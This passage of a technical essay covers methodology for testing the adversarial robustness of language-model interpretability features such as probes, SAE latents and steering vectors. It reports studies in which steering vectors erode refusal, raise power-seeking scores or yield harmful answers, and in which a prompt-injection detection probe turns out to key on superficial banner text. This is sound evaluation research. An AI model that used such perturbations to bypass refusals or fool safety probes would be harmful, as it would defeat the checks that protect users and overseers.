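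However, a random push can flip refusal without pointing close to the refusal direction if it is long enough. Its typical cosine with any fixed direction is 1/64, or 0.016, so a push 0.75 times as long as the activation typically moves it along the refusal direction by about 1.2 percent of the activation's length. If refusal depended linearly on the activation and flipped after a shift of 2 percent of that length on every request, random pushes would flip it about 4.4 percent of the time, close to the 4.6 percent in the table. For 387 in 1,000 directions to break five or more of the 100 requests, the model would need to be within about 0.3 percent of the activation's length of complying on five of them. That is possible if a few requests are borderline. A cosine near zero doesn't rule out overlap with the refusal direction either, because a 2 percent shift requires a cosine of only about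 −0.03.

A better argument against overlap is that the vectors had different effects on different requests. If a single refusal direction explained all the effects, the requests would have a fixed order of difficulty, and any vector that made the model comply with a hard request would also make it comply with all the easier ones. Korznikov and colleagues found only a slight tendency of this kind. An SAE vector's success on one request usually did little to predict its success on another.

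The two studies are compatible if refusal depends on several directions, as some research on refusal suggests. The main direction could explain most of the effect of behaviour vectors, which overlap with it substantially. Random vectors would also act through the other directions, which might matter for different requests. *Rogue Scalpel* acknowledges that refusal is easy to undo along a single direction, and disputes only that this is the full explanation.

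*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) supports the view that overlap with the refusal direction only partly explains why steering reduces safety. It reports that removing the refusal direction from a steering vector does not fully restore safety, and that a separate component accounts for the loss of safety but contributes little to the vector's intended effect. Checking a control's cosine with the refusal direction is therefore useful, but a low value doesn't make the control neutral.

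### Comparing the target with many controls

Whichever explanation is right, the tester needs to know how far a target vector's effect lies outside the range of effects that control vectors produce. The unsteered model is the wrong comparison, because if adding any vector of that length changes the behaviour, a difference from the unsteered model is not evidence about the target vector's meaning.

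A single control can't show how much the effects of unrelated steering vectors vary. In *Rogue Scalpel*, Llama 3.1-8B gave harmful answers 12.4 percent of the time when steered with a vector for Russian and 9.9 percent for Turkish, but only 2.4 percent for French and 0.9 percent for Arabic. A researcher who used just one of these vectors as a control could conclude that unrelated vectors are harmful or almost harmless, depending on the language.

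A commenter on *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* ran a quick replication with one Gaussian random vector as a control. The target vector raised a model's power-seeking score from 19 to 33, and the control raised it to 24. The target vector probably had some effect beyond that of a random vector, but one draw isn't enough to estimate how often a random vector would reach 33.

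Suppose an unsteered model misbehaves in 50 percent of runs and the target vector raises this to 70 percent. If the effects of control vectors are roughly normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, only about 2 percent of controls would raise the rate by 20 points or more. With a standard deviation of 20 points, 16 percent would, and the target vector's effect would not be unusual. Even then, a researcher who tested only one control would have about a one in five chance of getting a rate within 5 points of the unsteered rate, and might report that control as neutral.

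The average effect of the controls is zero in both cases, so reporting only the average would hide the difference. The tester should report every control's result, including both signs of each vector, and state how many controls matched or exceeded the target. With few runs per vector, chance also widens the spread. At a true rate of 50 percent, 50 runs give a standard error of 7 percentage points, so the target and the controls should have the same number of runs.

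If a study tries several target vectors and emphasizes the most effective one, it needs to select its controls the same way. If five target vectors are no better than controls, there is still a 23 percent chance that at least one of them lands in the top 5 percent of control effects. A fair test compares the best target vector with the largest effect in groups of five controls.

The comparison also has to use the same layer and length. When the team did this on a single request, SAE directions produced harmful answers 1 to 4 percentage points more often than random directions. The two appear equally harmful for Llama in the table, where the team applied them at different layers. Later layers were generally less vulnerable, which may explain why the difference disappeared there. If the target comes from a contrast between texts, most of the controls should come from unrelated contrasts processed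 in the same way.

Testers should check coherence separately for each vector, since two vectors of equal length can damage the text by different amounts. If half of a control's outputs are gibberish and the scorer counts gibberish as harmless, the control will look safer than it is. Testers should report incoherent outputs as their own category and compare the target with controls that produce a similar share of readable text. If they drop every control that damages the model but keep a target that does the same, the target will look more specific than it is.

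## Giving every feature the same attack budget

Suppose an attack flips one feature after 1,000 steps at the embeddings and fails to flip another after 10 steps at a middle layer. The second feature may be more robust, or the tester may have attacked it less. Attacks can rank features only if every feature gets the same attack budget. The budget covers the size of the perturbation, where it enters, how hard the optimizer searches, what access the optimizer has to the model, and what the attack must leave unchanged. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), a survey of attacks on image classifiers, recommends that evaluations of a defence report the budget an attacker needs to break it.

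Most optimized searches on activations use projected gradient descent, the method that Ford and colleagues applied to images. For a readout r that starts above its threshold, one round is

δ ← Π(δ − η ∇r(x + δ))

where x is the original activation, η is the step size and Π projects the result back into the set of allowed perturbations. If the limit is a Euclidean length ε, Π shrinks any longer perturbation to length ε. Tokens can't change by small steps, so attacks on text often use the gradient only to shortlist promising replacements. They then run the model on the shortlisted texts and keep the best one.

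### Size, place and access

A limit on perturbation size treats features equally only if the norm suits all of them. In the worked example, the L2 flip distance is 2 however the weights are arranged. The L∞ flip distance is the margin, also 2, divided by the sum of the weights' absolute values. If the weight is spread evenly over all 4,096 coordinates, that sum is 64, and the readout flips when every coordinate changes by 0.03. If all the weight is on one coordinate, that coordinate has to change by 2. An L∞ limit therefore makes the evenly spread readout look 64 times more fragile, although rotating the coordinates would turn one readout into the other. Since the residual stream has no privileged basis, L2 is usually the better choice for activations.

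When attacks are compared across layers or models, the limit on their size has to scale with the activations, as it does for random noise. *Steerable by Design* (2026) tests whether an attacker can undo steering by subtracting the concept's direction from the activations at a layer three quarters of the way through each model. It sets the subtracted vector's length to a multiple of the median activation length at that layer.

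The place of entry includes the layer and the token positions. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) turned language models into classifiers for tasks such as spam detection and trained them to resist adversarial tokens at the end of the prompt. On the spam task, the larger models kept most of this resistance when the attacker inserted the tokens 90 percent of the way through the prompt. No model reliably resisted tokens at the start. Robustness at one position is therefore weak evidence of robustness at another, so a tester should attack every feature at the same positions.

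The attack budget also depends on the number of token positions attacked. If the limit applies to each token separately, an attack on 400 tokens can have twice the total L2 norm of an attack on 100. Using the same texts for every feature avoids this problem. When the features need different texts, the tester can match the texts' lengths and limit the total norm of each attack.

Access to gradients is a large advantage, but an attacker who sees only the readout's value can often make up for it. For a linear readout in 4,096 dimensions, the attacker can nudge each coordinate in turn and record the change. After 4,097 evaluations, including one of the original activation, the attacker knows w exactly and needs a push of only 2. The best of 4,097 random directions would need a push of about 35. An attacker who sees only the final verdict learns less from each evaluation. A comparison should therefore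 use the same search method, with the same access, for every feature.

### Counting the tries

An optimizer tries many perturbations and returns the most damaging one, while the result for a random baseline is often an average. Part of the difference between the two results therefore comes from the number of tries.

A random direction's component along w behaves like a standard normal variable divided by √d. Among N draws from a standard normal, the largest is roughly the value t that one draw in N exceeds. The chance of exceeding t falls roughly as e^(−t²/2), which gives t ≈ √(2 ln N). The best of N random directions therefore has a component along the attack direction of about

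√(2 ln N / d)

This is slightly too high for realistic values of N. For 1,000 draws it gives t = 3.7, while the exact average of the largest draw is 3.24. The table uses the exact averages for the worked example. In that example, a single random push needs a length of about 55 to have a 1 percent chance of success.

| Search | Component along the attack direction | Length needed to flip |
|---|---|---|
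| Best of 10 random directions | 0.024 | 83 |
| Best of 1,000 | 0.051 | 40 |
| Best of 1 million | 0.076 | 26 |
| Best of 1 billion | 0.095 | 21 |
| One gradient step | 1 | 2 |

More tries help, but very slowly. An even chance of success at length 10 would take more than 10³⁷ random directions.

The number of random pushes tried also affects how strong an optimized attack looks at a fixed size. At length 20, an optimized push changes the readout 80 times as much as the average random push, but only 20 times as much as the most effective of 1,000 random pushes. A tester should therefore compare the largest effect found by optimization with the largest found by random sampling, using the same number of evaluations for each.

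A gradient step takes more computation than a random try, so the two can't be counted equally. Howe and colleagues use the standard approximation that a backward pass through a model takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, which makes a gradient step equivalent to about three random tries. To match an attack with 100 steps and five restarts, the random search should therefore get 1,500 tries. All the restarts count, even if the tester reports only the best one.

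Giving random search and the optimized attack the same number of tries doesn't remove the geometric gap between them. With 1,000 tries, random search still needs a perturbation 20 times as long as the optimized one. Comparing the optimized result with the largest effect found by random search shows how much the gradient adds beyond making many tries.

### Optimized and random tokens

Chan and colleagues compared gradient-guided token replacements in text with matched random ones and found that the gradient-guided replacements disrupted models more. Their attack visits randomly chosen positions, uses the gradient to shortlist 50 tokens for each, tests each one in the model and keeps the one that increases the loss most. If none increases the loss, the original token stays. For each accepted replacement, the control puts a random token at the same position.

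This equalizes the place and number of edits, but not the search effort, because the attack scores 50 candidates per position and the control draws one. Chan and colleagues also varied the length of the shortlist, which shows how much the extra candidates matter. These are the losses for GPT-2 when the attack may change up to 30 percent of the tokens:

| Replacement tokens | Mean loss |
|---|---|
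| None | 3.92 |
| Random, one draw per position | 8.52 |
| Gradient-guided, 1 candidate | 8.91 |
| Gradient-guided, 50 candidates | 11.03 |
| Gradient-guided, 100 candidates | 11.65 |

The attack beats the random control by 0.39 with a single candidate and by 2.51 with 50, so about 85 percent of the advantage depends on scoring more candidates. Those extra candidates were also selected using the gradient, so random tokens might not have done as well. The missing control would try 50 random tokens at each position and keep the most damaging one. Li and colleagues' test of SAE latents has a similar mismatch, because it compares a single reworded text with an attack that selects from many tokens. The attack by Chan and colleagues also targets the model's loss, so it can't show how easily an attack aimed at a particular readout would succeed.

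A random baseline is fairer when it makes repeated attempts. The research nonprofit FAR.AI used one in its 2024 post *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, which tested language models of up to about a billion parameters as classifiers. Both of its attacks added ten tokens to the text. One used gradients to improve the tokens, and the other repeatedly drew ten new random tokens until the classifier made a mistake or the budget ran out. The post describes the random search as a much weaker attack.

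In the later paper, Howe and colleagues extended the work to models of up to 14 billion parameters and gave the random search 1,280 tries. On three of the tasks, the gradient attack ran for ten steps and tested 128 candidate texts at each step, also 1,280 in total, so the two searches had almost equal numbers of evaluations. On three other tasks, the gradient attack ran for only two steps, so the random search had five times as many evaluations.

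Training against the random search gave limited protection from the gradient attack. In the paper, it reduced the gradient attack's success rate against small models from above 95 percent to below 75 percent, and larger models gained less. The 2024 post had reported the opposite, with only the larger models benefiting. The post evaluated the models with ten gradient steps and the paper with as many as 128. Other parts of the setup also changed, but the reversal is a reason to distrust any ranking measured at only one attack strength.

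### Fooling the readout or changing the representation

When a perturbation flips a probe's output, the probe may have failed, or it may have correctly detected a change in the model. Suppose a perturbation at an early layer turns off a probe for French. If the model continues the text in French, the attack has made the probe fail. If the model switches to English, the perturbation has probably changed what the model represents, and the probe has correctly detected the change. Both cases count as successful attacks unless the budget specifies what must stay the same.

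A perturbed text must first keep the meaning relevant to the feature. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025), which tests language models on programming tasks, separates edits that swap a word such as "max" for "min" from edits that replace a common word with obscure jargon. A model should change its answer after the swap but not after the jargon edit. An automatic similarity score may not distinguish the two kinds of edit, because replacing one word with its opposite leaves the text almost identical.

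The second requirement concerns the model's behaviour:

| Relevant meaning of the text | Model's behaviour | Likely explanation of a flip |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | The attack fooled the readout |
| Same | Changes as the feature predicts | The attack changed the representation |
| Different | Changes to match | The readout followed a real change |
| Different | Same | Unclear, since the model may not use the feature here |

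In the second row the model itself has made a mistake, which may be dangerous, but replacing the probe wouldn't fix it.

To impose the condition on an optimizer, the tester limits the KL divergence between the original and perturbed next-token probabilities. The divergence caused by harmless rewordings of the same texts is a reasonable limit. The projection and the random baseline must both satisfy this limit and the limit on perturbation size.

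The effect of the condition is easy to calculate in a simplified linear case. Suppose that only some directions in the activation space affect the output, and that a share s of the squared length of w lies in those directions. An attack that must leave the output unchanged can use only the rest of w, so the flip distance rises from r* to

r* / √(1 − s)

When the output is held fixed, flipping a readout with a flip distance of 2 and s = 0.96 takes a push of 10. If a tenth of all dimensions affect the output, a random readout has s of about 0.1, and its flip distance rises only from 2 to 2.1. A large increase means that the readout relies mostly on directions the model also uses, which the flip distance alone doesn't show. If holding the output fixed makes a readout no harder to flip, the readout has little connection to the model's behaviour.

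The tester has to measure an output that depends on the feature. Next-token probabilities in the middle of a word may stay the same even when the model no longer represents the language correctly. For the French probe, the tester should let the model continue the text and check which language it writes in. Only a change of language counts, because large perturbations also disrupt the output in many ways unrelated to French.

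### Steering vectors under adversarial rewording

These criteria let us judge a recent claim that steering vectors are fragile. In *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, Le and Le (2026) steered five models towards personas such as conscientiousness and asked them yes-or-no questions. Three standard text attacks then reworded each question by replacing words with synonyms, altering characters or filling in words with another language model. The attacks searched for a wording that lowered the probability of the answer that fits the persona, and stopped once that probability fell below 0.3.

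Le and Le report that this probability fell to around 0.25 or lower for almost every steering method and model. The uniformity comes largely from the stopping rule, since a successful attack always ends below 0.3. The fall also says little about steering, as their averages for one steering method on the conscientiousness questions show:

| Model | Unsteered | Steered | Steered, after the attack |
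|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.14 |

Steering raised the average probability by at most 0.06, and the attack lowered it by at least 0.51. Cancelling the steering would only have returned the probability to its unsteered value, so most of the drop must come from the model answering the reworded question differently, with or without steering.

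A second measure avoids this problem by comparing the steered and unsteered models on the same wording. It is the share of questions on which steering still pushes the answer in the intended direction. In the worst case, this share fell from 74 to 10 percent. In several other cases, it was close to 50 percent before the attack and stayed there.

Even the large falls are hard to interpret, because the attack selected wordings on which the steered model did badly. If the benefit of steering varied randomly between wordings, the attack would still tend to select those with little benefit. Testing random rewordings, or rewordings chosen by attacking the unsteered model, would show the size of this effect, but the main results include neither.

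Le and Le also count how often the attack reduced the benefit of steering by any amount, and present the high rates as a sign of fragility. If rewording raised the benefit as often as it lowered it, the rate would be about 50 percent by chance alone. The rates for Qwen3-30B-A3B on three personas are between 50 and 70 percent. Those for Llama-3.2-3B are mostly between 69 and 98 percent, which is harder to attribute to chance but could still reflect selection.

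The budget is reasonably fair for comparing steering methods, which faced the same questions and attacks. It is less fair for comparing personas, because the search works through a question word by word and longer questions offer more attempts. For each Qwen model in the table, the attack's success rates on the conscientiousness questions are roughly 90 percent and differ by only about a percentage point across the four methods. Le and Le conclude that no method is consistently robust, but such a strong attack could hide real differences between them. The study shows that rewording easily changes a steered model's answers, but not that the steering vectors are more fragile than the models' unsteered answers.

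### Why failed attacks prove little

An attack may fail because the feature is robust or because the optimizer took too few steps, used a bad step size or started from a poor point. Gradient masking is a more systematic cause of failure. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) uses the term for defences that leave an attacker without useful gradients. Some defences do this by adding randomness, and others by chaining so many computations together that the gradient vanishes or explodes. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) points out that the damaging perturbation still exists in a masked model, but following the gradient no longer finds it.

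These papers study defences for classifiers, but a readout's gradient can also be masked by accident. If a sparse autoencoder sets negative values to zero, a latent that is off has a gradient of exactly zero, which gives an optimizer no direction for turning it on. A probe that converts its raw value into a probability has a similar problem. When the raw value is 20, the probability differs from 1 by about two parts in a billion, so float32 arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1 and the gradient to zero.

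This kind of masking makes the most confident readouts look the most robust, which distorts the comparison even when every feature gets the same number of attack steps. Optimizing each feature's raw value, before any threshold or conversion, fixes this.

The random search is also a check on the optimizer. *Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020) uses a similar test: perturbations taken from another model should do less damage than an attack with full access to the target. If they do more, the full-access attack is weak. Similarly, if a gradient search flips fewer readouts than the best of an equal number of random tries, something is wrong with the search. For a linear probe attacked at its own layer, the calculated flip distance is an even stricter check.

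### Budget curves

A single success rate can't show whether a search has finished. The tester should raise the budget in stages and plot the success rate, once with more steps at a fixed perturbation size and once with larger perturbations at a fixed number of steps. According to *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021), if a model has useful gradients, success should rise in both cases and reach 100 percent when perturbation size is unlimited. If a curve stays flat at 20 percent while the size limit grows tenfold, the optimizer has probably failed, because a large enough perturbation always flips a linear readout.

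An abnormal curve can reveal a bad search, but a normal-looking curve is weaker evidence and can't guarantee that the search was good. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers treat a list of five such warning signs as sufficient, although some masked models don't show them. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes another, subtler condition that causes standard attacks to overestimate robustness.

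Curves also show when equal effort is misleading. Suppose two features have the same flip distance, but the optimizer needs 20 steps to find it for one and 200 for the other. The first looks more fragile after 50 steps, but they look the same after 500. To support a claim about the smallest perturbation that flips each feature, the tester should increase the effort until every curve levels off. The result at 50 steps is the relevant one if the claim is about an attacker with limited resources.

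Howe and colleagues found that success usually rises smoothly with computation, and they fit the rise with

log₁₀(p / (1 − p)) = a log₁₀ κ + b

where p is the success rate, κ is here the amount of computation, and a and b are fitted constants. On this curve, a change in the odds of success has its largest effect on p when p is one half.

Suppose a is 1 and one feature takes twice as much computation to flip as another. A budget that flips the easier feature half the time flips the harder one 33 percent of the time. A budget that flips the easier one 99 percent of the time flips the harder one 98 percent of the time. With 200 texts per feature, the first difference is more than three standard errors and the second is less than one. The difference is also hard to detect at very small budgets, where the flip rates might be 1 and 0.5 percent.

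FAR.AI suspected a ceiling of this kind in its 2024 results. Small models seemed to vary less in robustness across training checkpoints than large ones did, possibly because the attack almost always succeeded on the small models. For the later paper, Howe and colleagues varied the attack strength by task to keep success rates away from 0 and 100 percent.

A good main budget is one at which the comparison features flip about half the time. The tester should choose it on separate texts, using only the comparison features, and then apply it unchanged to the target. Tuning the budget until the target flips half the time would determine the result in advance. If the comparison features differ so much that no budget suits them all, the tester can report the perturbation size at which each feature reaches a 50 percent flip rate with the same search effort. If the target never flips at the main budget,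 the tester should retest it and all the comparison features at a larger one.

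## Choosing comparison features that are not expected to be robust

Suppose a tester flips a probe for harmful requests with an optimized perturbation of length 3. That length alone doesn't show whether the probe is fragile, because optimized attacks usually flip random readouts too. The tester also needs to run the same test on comparison features. If arbitrary features flip just as easily, the result reflects the attack and the number of dimensions rather than the target feature. Most comparison features should be ones the tester already has reason to expect to be fragile, and a few should be ones expected to survive.

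*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a well-known warning from neuroscience. In 2009, researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had run many statistical tests without correcting for their number. The paper reports a similar result in a language model, where a probe predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance although the network's weights were random. Correcting for multiple tests removes false positives that come from running many tests, but it doesn't remove effects that are large compared with chance and no larger than in a randomized network.

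Each kind of comparison feature tests a different explanation:

| Comparison feature | What it means if the target is no more robust |
|---|---|
| Random direction | The geometry of the activations explains the result |
| Probe trained on arbitrary labels | Fitting a probe gives this much robustness without a real feature |
| Superficial feature, such as formatting | Other easily readable properties are just as robust |
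| Latent from a randomly initialized network | The result doesn't depend on what the network learned |
| Feature expected to be robust, such as language | The test may be unable to detect robustness |

### Useful features that are not robust

A readout can be easy to flip and still carry real information. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, give a formal definition of such features for classifiers. A feature is a function f that turns an input x into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. The label y is +1 or −1. For some ρ above zero, the feature is ρ-useful if

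E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

where E is the average over the data. For some γ above zero, it is γ-robustly useful if

E[min y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

where the minimum is over all allowed perturbations δ. A useful but non-robust feature agrees with the label on undisturbed inputs, but the worst allowed perturbations reverse the agreement. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) applies the same definitions to the activations in a network's second-to-last layer.

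For a linear readout with weights of length 1, the worst push of length ε lowers y · f by ε/s, where s is the standard deviation of the readout over the data. In the earlier covariance example, the French probe's readings averaged 2 on either side of its threshold, with a standard deviation of 2.15, so its usefulness is 2/2.15, or 0.93. Worst-case pushes of length 1 halve this, and those longer than 2 make it negative. Whether the probe counts as robustly useful or non-robust therefore depends on the attack budget.

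The definition averages over inputs, so a feature can meet it even if many inputs flip. If half the texts have a margin of 0.5 and the other half 3.5, the average is still 2 and the feature counts as robustly useful against pushes of length 1, although those pushes flip half the texts.

Ilyas and colleagues also showed that attacks can exploit informative patterns. They perturbed each training image slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned it to a target class, then relabelled the image with that class. The new labels looked wrong to people, but a network trained on these images classified ordinary test images well. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also predict the class in ordinary images.

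Other researchers dispute how general this explanation is. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the non-robust patterns are useful in the same way as ordinary image features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates attacks that use such patterns from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues had already acknowledged that attacks of the second type exist.

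A random readout's value has almost no correlation with any label of interest, so a comparison with random readouts only shows whether the target is harder to flip than something meaningless. To learn whether the target is harder to flip than other informative features, the tester also needs comparison features that are accurate but probably fragile. If the attack replaces single tokens, one candidate is whether the text contains the word "not", since one edit can change the answer.

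### Random directions with matched thresholds

The easiest comparison feature to make is a readout with a random weight vector of length 1. It has no natural threshold, so the tester has to choose one. Choosing a threshold that gives it the target's margin is a mistake if the attack enters at the readout's own layer, because the two flip distances are then equal by construction. A better choice is the threshold at which the random readout is on for the same share of texts as the target.

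The distribution of the directions matters, as it does for random perturbations. The readout in the worked example is harder to flip than about 89 percent of random readouts with a threshold of zero, but this may be only because activations vary more along its direction. To rule this out, the tester can draw directions using the covariance of real activations and keep those along which activations vary about as much as they do along the target readout's direction.

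The French probe still differs from a comparison direction after this correction. Suppose activations vary just as much along the comparison direction, with a standard deviation of 2.15, but follow a single normal distribution centred on the threshold. About 36 percent of texts then lie within 1 of the threshold, whereas only about 11 percent of French texts have a margin below 1 on the French probe. The percentages differ because the probe has a gap between French and English texts and the comparison direction does not.

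In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) inserted three artificial embedding vectors into the system part of a prompt and trained a readout to tell harmful prompts from safe ones by how much attention the model paid to the vectors. They compared vectors optimized for this purpose with random vectors of the same lengths. The scores below are AUROCs for a linear readout on 100 harmful and 100 safe prompts. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores above a randomly chosen safe one.

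| Model | Learned vectors | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.931 | 0.944 |
| Mistral | 0.964 | 0.906 |
| Qwen | 0.932 | 0.896 |

On Llama, the random vectors worked about as well as the learned ones, and with so few prompts, the difference of 0.013 could easily be chance. The learned vectors did better on the other two models, so the conclusion depends on the model. The learned vectors also received 17 to 27 times as much attention, which would look like strong evidence for them without the random vectors as a comparison.

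This experiment tests only the inserted vectors, because both versions had a readout trained on real labels. It measures only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether either version would resist an attack.

### Probes trained on arbitrary labels

Unlike a random direction, a trained probe is fitted to data. Training a second probe in the same way on meaningless labels shows how much the fitting itself contributes to robustness.

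Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed a version of this test for probes that label each word with its part of speech. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and used the same tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn this control task only by memorizing the tag of each word. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. These are their results for the first layer of ELMo, an early language model:

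| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The second probe is slightly more accurate on the real task, but it is also much better at learning arbitrary tags, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo.

The control task is useful for robustness tests because its tags are arbitrary but still predictable in new sentences. If an attack flips the real tags and the arbitrary tags at the same distance, the real tags may be no more robust than the model's representation of word identity.

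High accuracy on a control task is ambiguous, however. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that a probe based on prompting reached 74.48 percent on a similar task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real task. This made it the least selective probe in the study by the usual rule, although another test there pointed to the opposite conclusion. That rule relies on the activations containing no information about the random labels. But the labels depend on the word, which the activations may encode, so a probe can do well without much capacity to memorize.

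Shuffling the labels across individual examples is a different test from a control task, because after a full shuffle the probe can't learn anything that applies to new texts. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes control tasks as assigning random labels to inputs, which doesn't separate the two.

In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) ran a full shuffle on a probe for prompt injection, meaning instructions in a web page that are meant to hijack an AI agent. The probe read 107,520 numbers from the internal state of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that processes images and text, and had only a few hundred training examples. With the real labels, it scored an AUROC of 0.998 on test pages that showed the instructions in a visible banner. When the team shuffled the training labels, the probe still scored 1.000 in training but only 0.492 against the real test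 labels.

The perfect training score is unsurprising, since a linear probe with far more weights than examples can usually fit any labels. The test score near 0.5 suggests that memorization doesn't explain the 0.998. But with about 20 attacked steps in the test set, a single meaningless probe could easily score between 0.37 and 0.63, so a tester should repeat the shuffle many times.

Flip distances, like scores, can be higher on training data than on new data. For example, if 400 training activations of length 80 are all perpendicular to one another, then however they are labeled, some linear probe has a flip distance of 80/√400 = 4 on every one of them. On new activations of the same length pointing in random directions, this probe's median flip distance is only 0.84. A meaningless probe can therefore look more robust than a real one when measured on its training data, so all flip distances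 should come from held-out texts.

The label shuffle should preserve any pattern that a probe could exploit without reading the feature. *Refit the Probe* (2026) probes small networks that track quantities such as parity through a sequence. Its control gives each sequence the complete series of labels from another sequence, which keeps any link between label and position. For parity, where guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5, ten shuffles across three model seeds gave accuracies between 0.498 and 0.502, while probes trained on the real labels were almost perfect.

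*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares its probes with two controls. The probes predict whether patching in an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the correct answer, which happens more often for states from early positions. One control gives every state at a position the same random label, so a probe can succeed by recognizing the position. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat the second control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone can't explain their accuracy.

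### Superficial features

Formatting, text length and the presence of a particular symbol are real properties that a probe can detect accurately. If a probe for harmful requests is no harder to flip than a probe for bullet points, the first probe's robustness is not evidence that the model represents harm in a special way.

Whether a superficial feature is fragile depends on the type of perturbation. Deleting a few characters can remove a bulleted list, but it may take a large perturbation to the activations to flip the output of a probe that detects bulleted lists. The tester should write down the expected result for each feature and each type of perturbation before running the test.

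The target readout may also be detecting a superficial feature. In the prompt-injection study, Li and colleagues replaced the malicious text in the banner with gibberish of the same length, font, colour and position. The probe separated these pages from clean ones with the same AUROC as before, 0.998. When the team compared malicious banners with gibberish ones, the AUROC was 0.489. A coloured rectangle without text scored much lower than the malicious banner, so the probe seems to respond to the presence of text in the banner, or to its visual style.

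The evidence doesn't show that the probe ignores meaning altogether. Malicious banners scored above harmless instructions such as ordinary interface messages, with an AUROC of 0.718, although the team used only five such messages. The gibberish also kept the character set and punctuation of the malicious text.

A probe of this kind could do very well in a robustness test, because it responds to any text in the banner and rewording the malicious instruction wouldn't flip its readout. Testers therefore also need changes that should flip the readout, such as replacing the malicious instruction with a harmless one. If the readout stays the same after those changes too, it is insensitive to the property it is supposed to detect.

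### Latents from randomly initialized networks

For SAE latents, a natural comparison is an SAE trained on a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. A language model explained each latent, then used the explanation to judge whether highlighted tokens in a text activate it. The resulting interpretability scores overlapped between the trained and random versions of the largest model, but the random versions of the smallest model scored lower than the trained one.

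One likely reason is that the input text already has structure, and random layers preserve much of it. The latents from random networks tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, which makes them easy to explain. In the trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. When Heap and colleagues replaced each token's embedding with new random noise every time the token appeared, the interpretability scores fell almost to chance. They stress that SAEs may still capture much that is specific to trained networks, which the average interpretability score does not reflect.

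Latents that respond to a single token make good comparison features for attacks on text. Replacing that token should turn the latent off, while edits elsewhere should have little effect. If latents from the trained network flip just as often under the same edits, they are no more robust than token detectors, even though their labels may sound abstract.

The method used to randomize the network affects the comparison. Heap and colleagues drew new weights with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix, and separately used the model's original weights from before training. The networks with redrawn weights resembled the trained ones more closely than the networks with pre-training weights did, perhaps because their weights were similar in size to the trained ones. Matching the size helps in a robustness test because a perturbation of fixed length disturbs a network more when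 its activations are small. They also tested a version that kept the trained embeddings and randomized the other layers, which shows how much of a result comes from the embeddings alone.

A random network can't continue a text sensibly, so the tester can't require an attack to preserve its behaviour. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by keeping the trained network and making part of the SAE random. In one version, the encoder weights stay at their random starting values, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder. Each latent is then a random direction with a learned threshold. In another version, the decoder is random and the encoder is trained.

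Across the tests, partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, and fully trained ones scored 0.90. On a test of targeted edits to the model's knowledge, the partly random SAEs scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. These scores don't measure resistance to attack, but they show that a convincing label for a latent is not a reason to expect the latent to be robust. For attacks on activations, the version with a random encoder is probably the better comparison, because its latents are computed from the same activations as the target.

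### Features that should be robust

If every comparison feature is fragile, a tester can't tell whether the target is fragile too or whether the test makes everything look fragile. The comparison set should therefore include a feature that ought to survive the perturbations. For small text edits, the language of a long text is a good choice, because almost every word is evidence for it and no single replacement changes the correct answer. Another good choice is whether the text is prose or computer code.

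If the attack flips the language feature as easily as random readouts, language might be fragile under this attack, its probe might be poor, or the attack might be so large that it flips everything. Until the tester finds out which, the target's result can't support a claim of special fragility. If language survives much longer than the random readouts, the test can detect a difference, so it is informative that the target doesn't show one.

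### Matching the comparison features to the target

A comparison feature can look robust for reasons unrelated to the feature. The most misleading case is a readout that never changes. An attack can't turn off a latent that is always off, and a probe that outputs "French" for every text may have a very large margin. Both can have a flip rate of zero. The definition by Ilyas and colleagues excludes constant features because they have no variance to rescale and no correlation with the label. The tester should drop readouts that are almost always on or almost always off, and check that the others respond when the property really changes.

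The firing rate, the share of texts on which a readout is on, has a large effect even among working readouts. The table is for a linear readout whose weight vector has length 1 and whose values are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and only the threshold varies.

| Firing rate | Median flip distance, all texts | Median flip distance, texts where it is on |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
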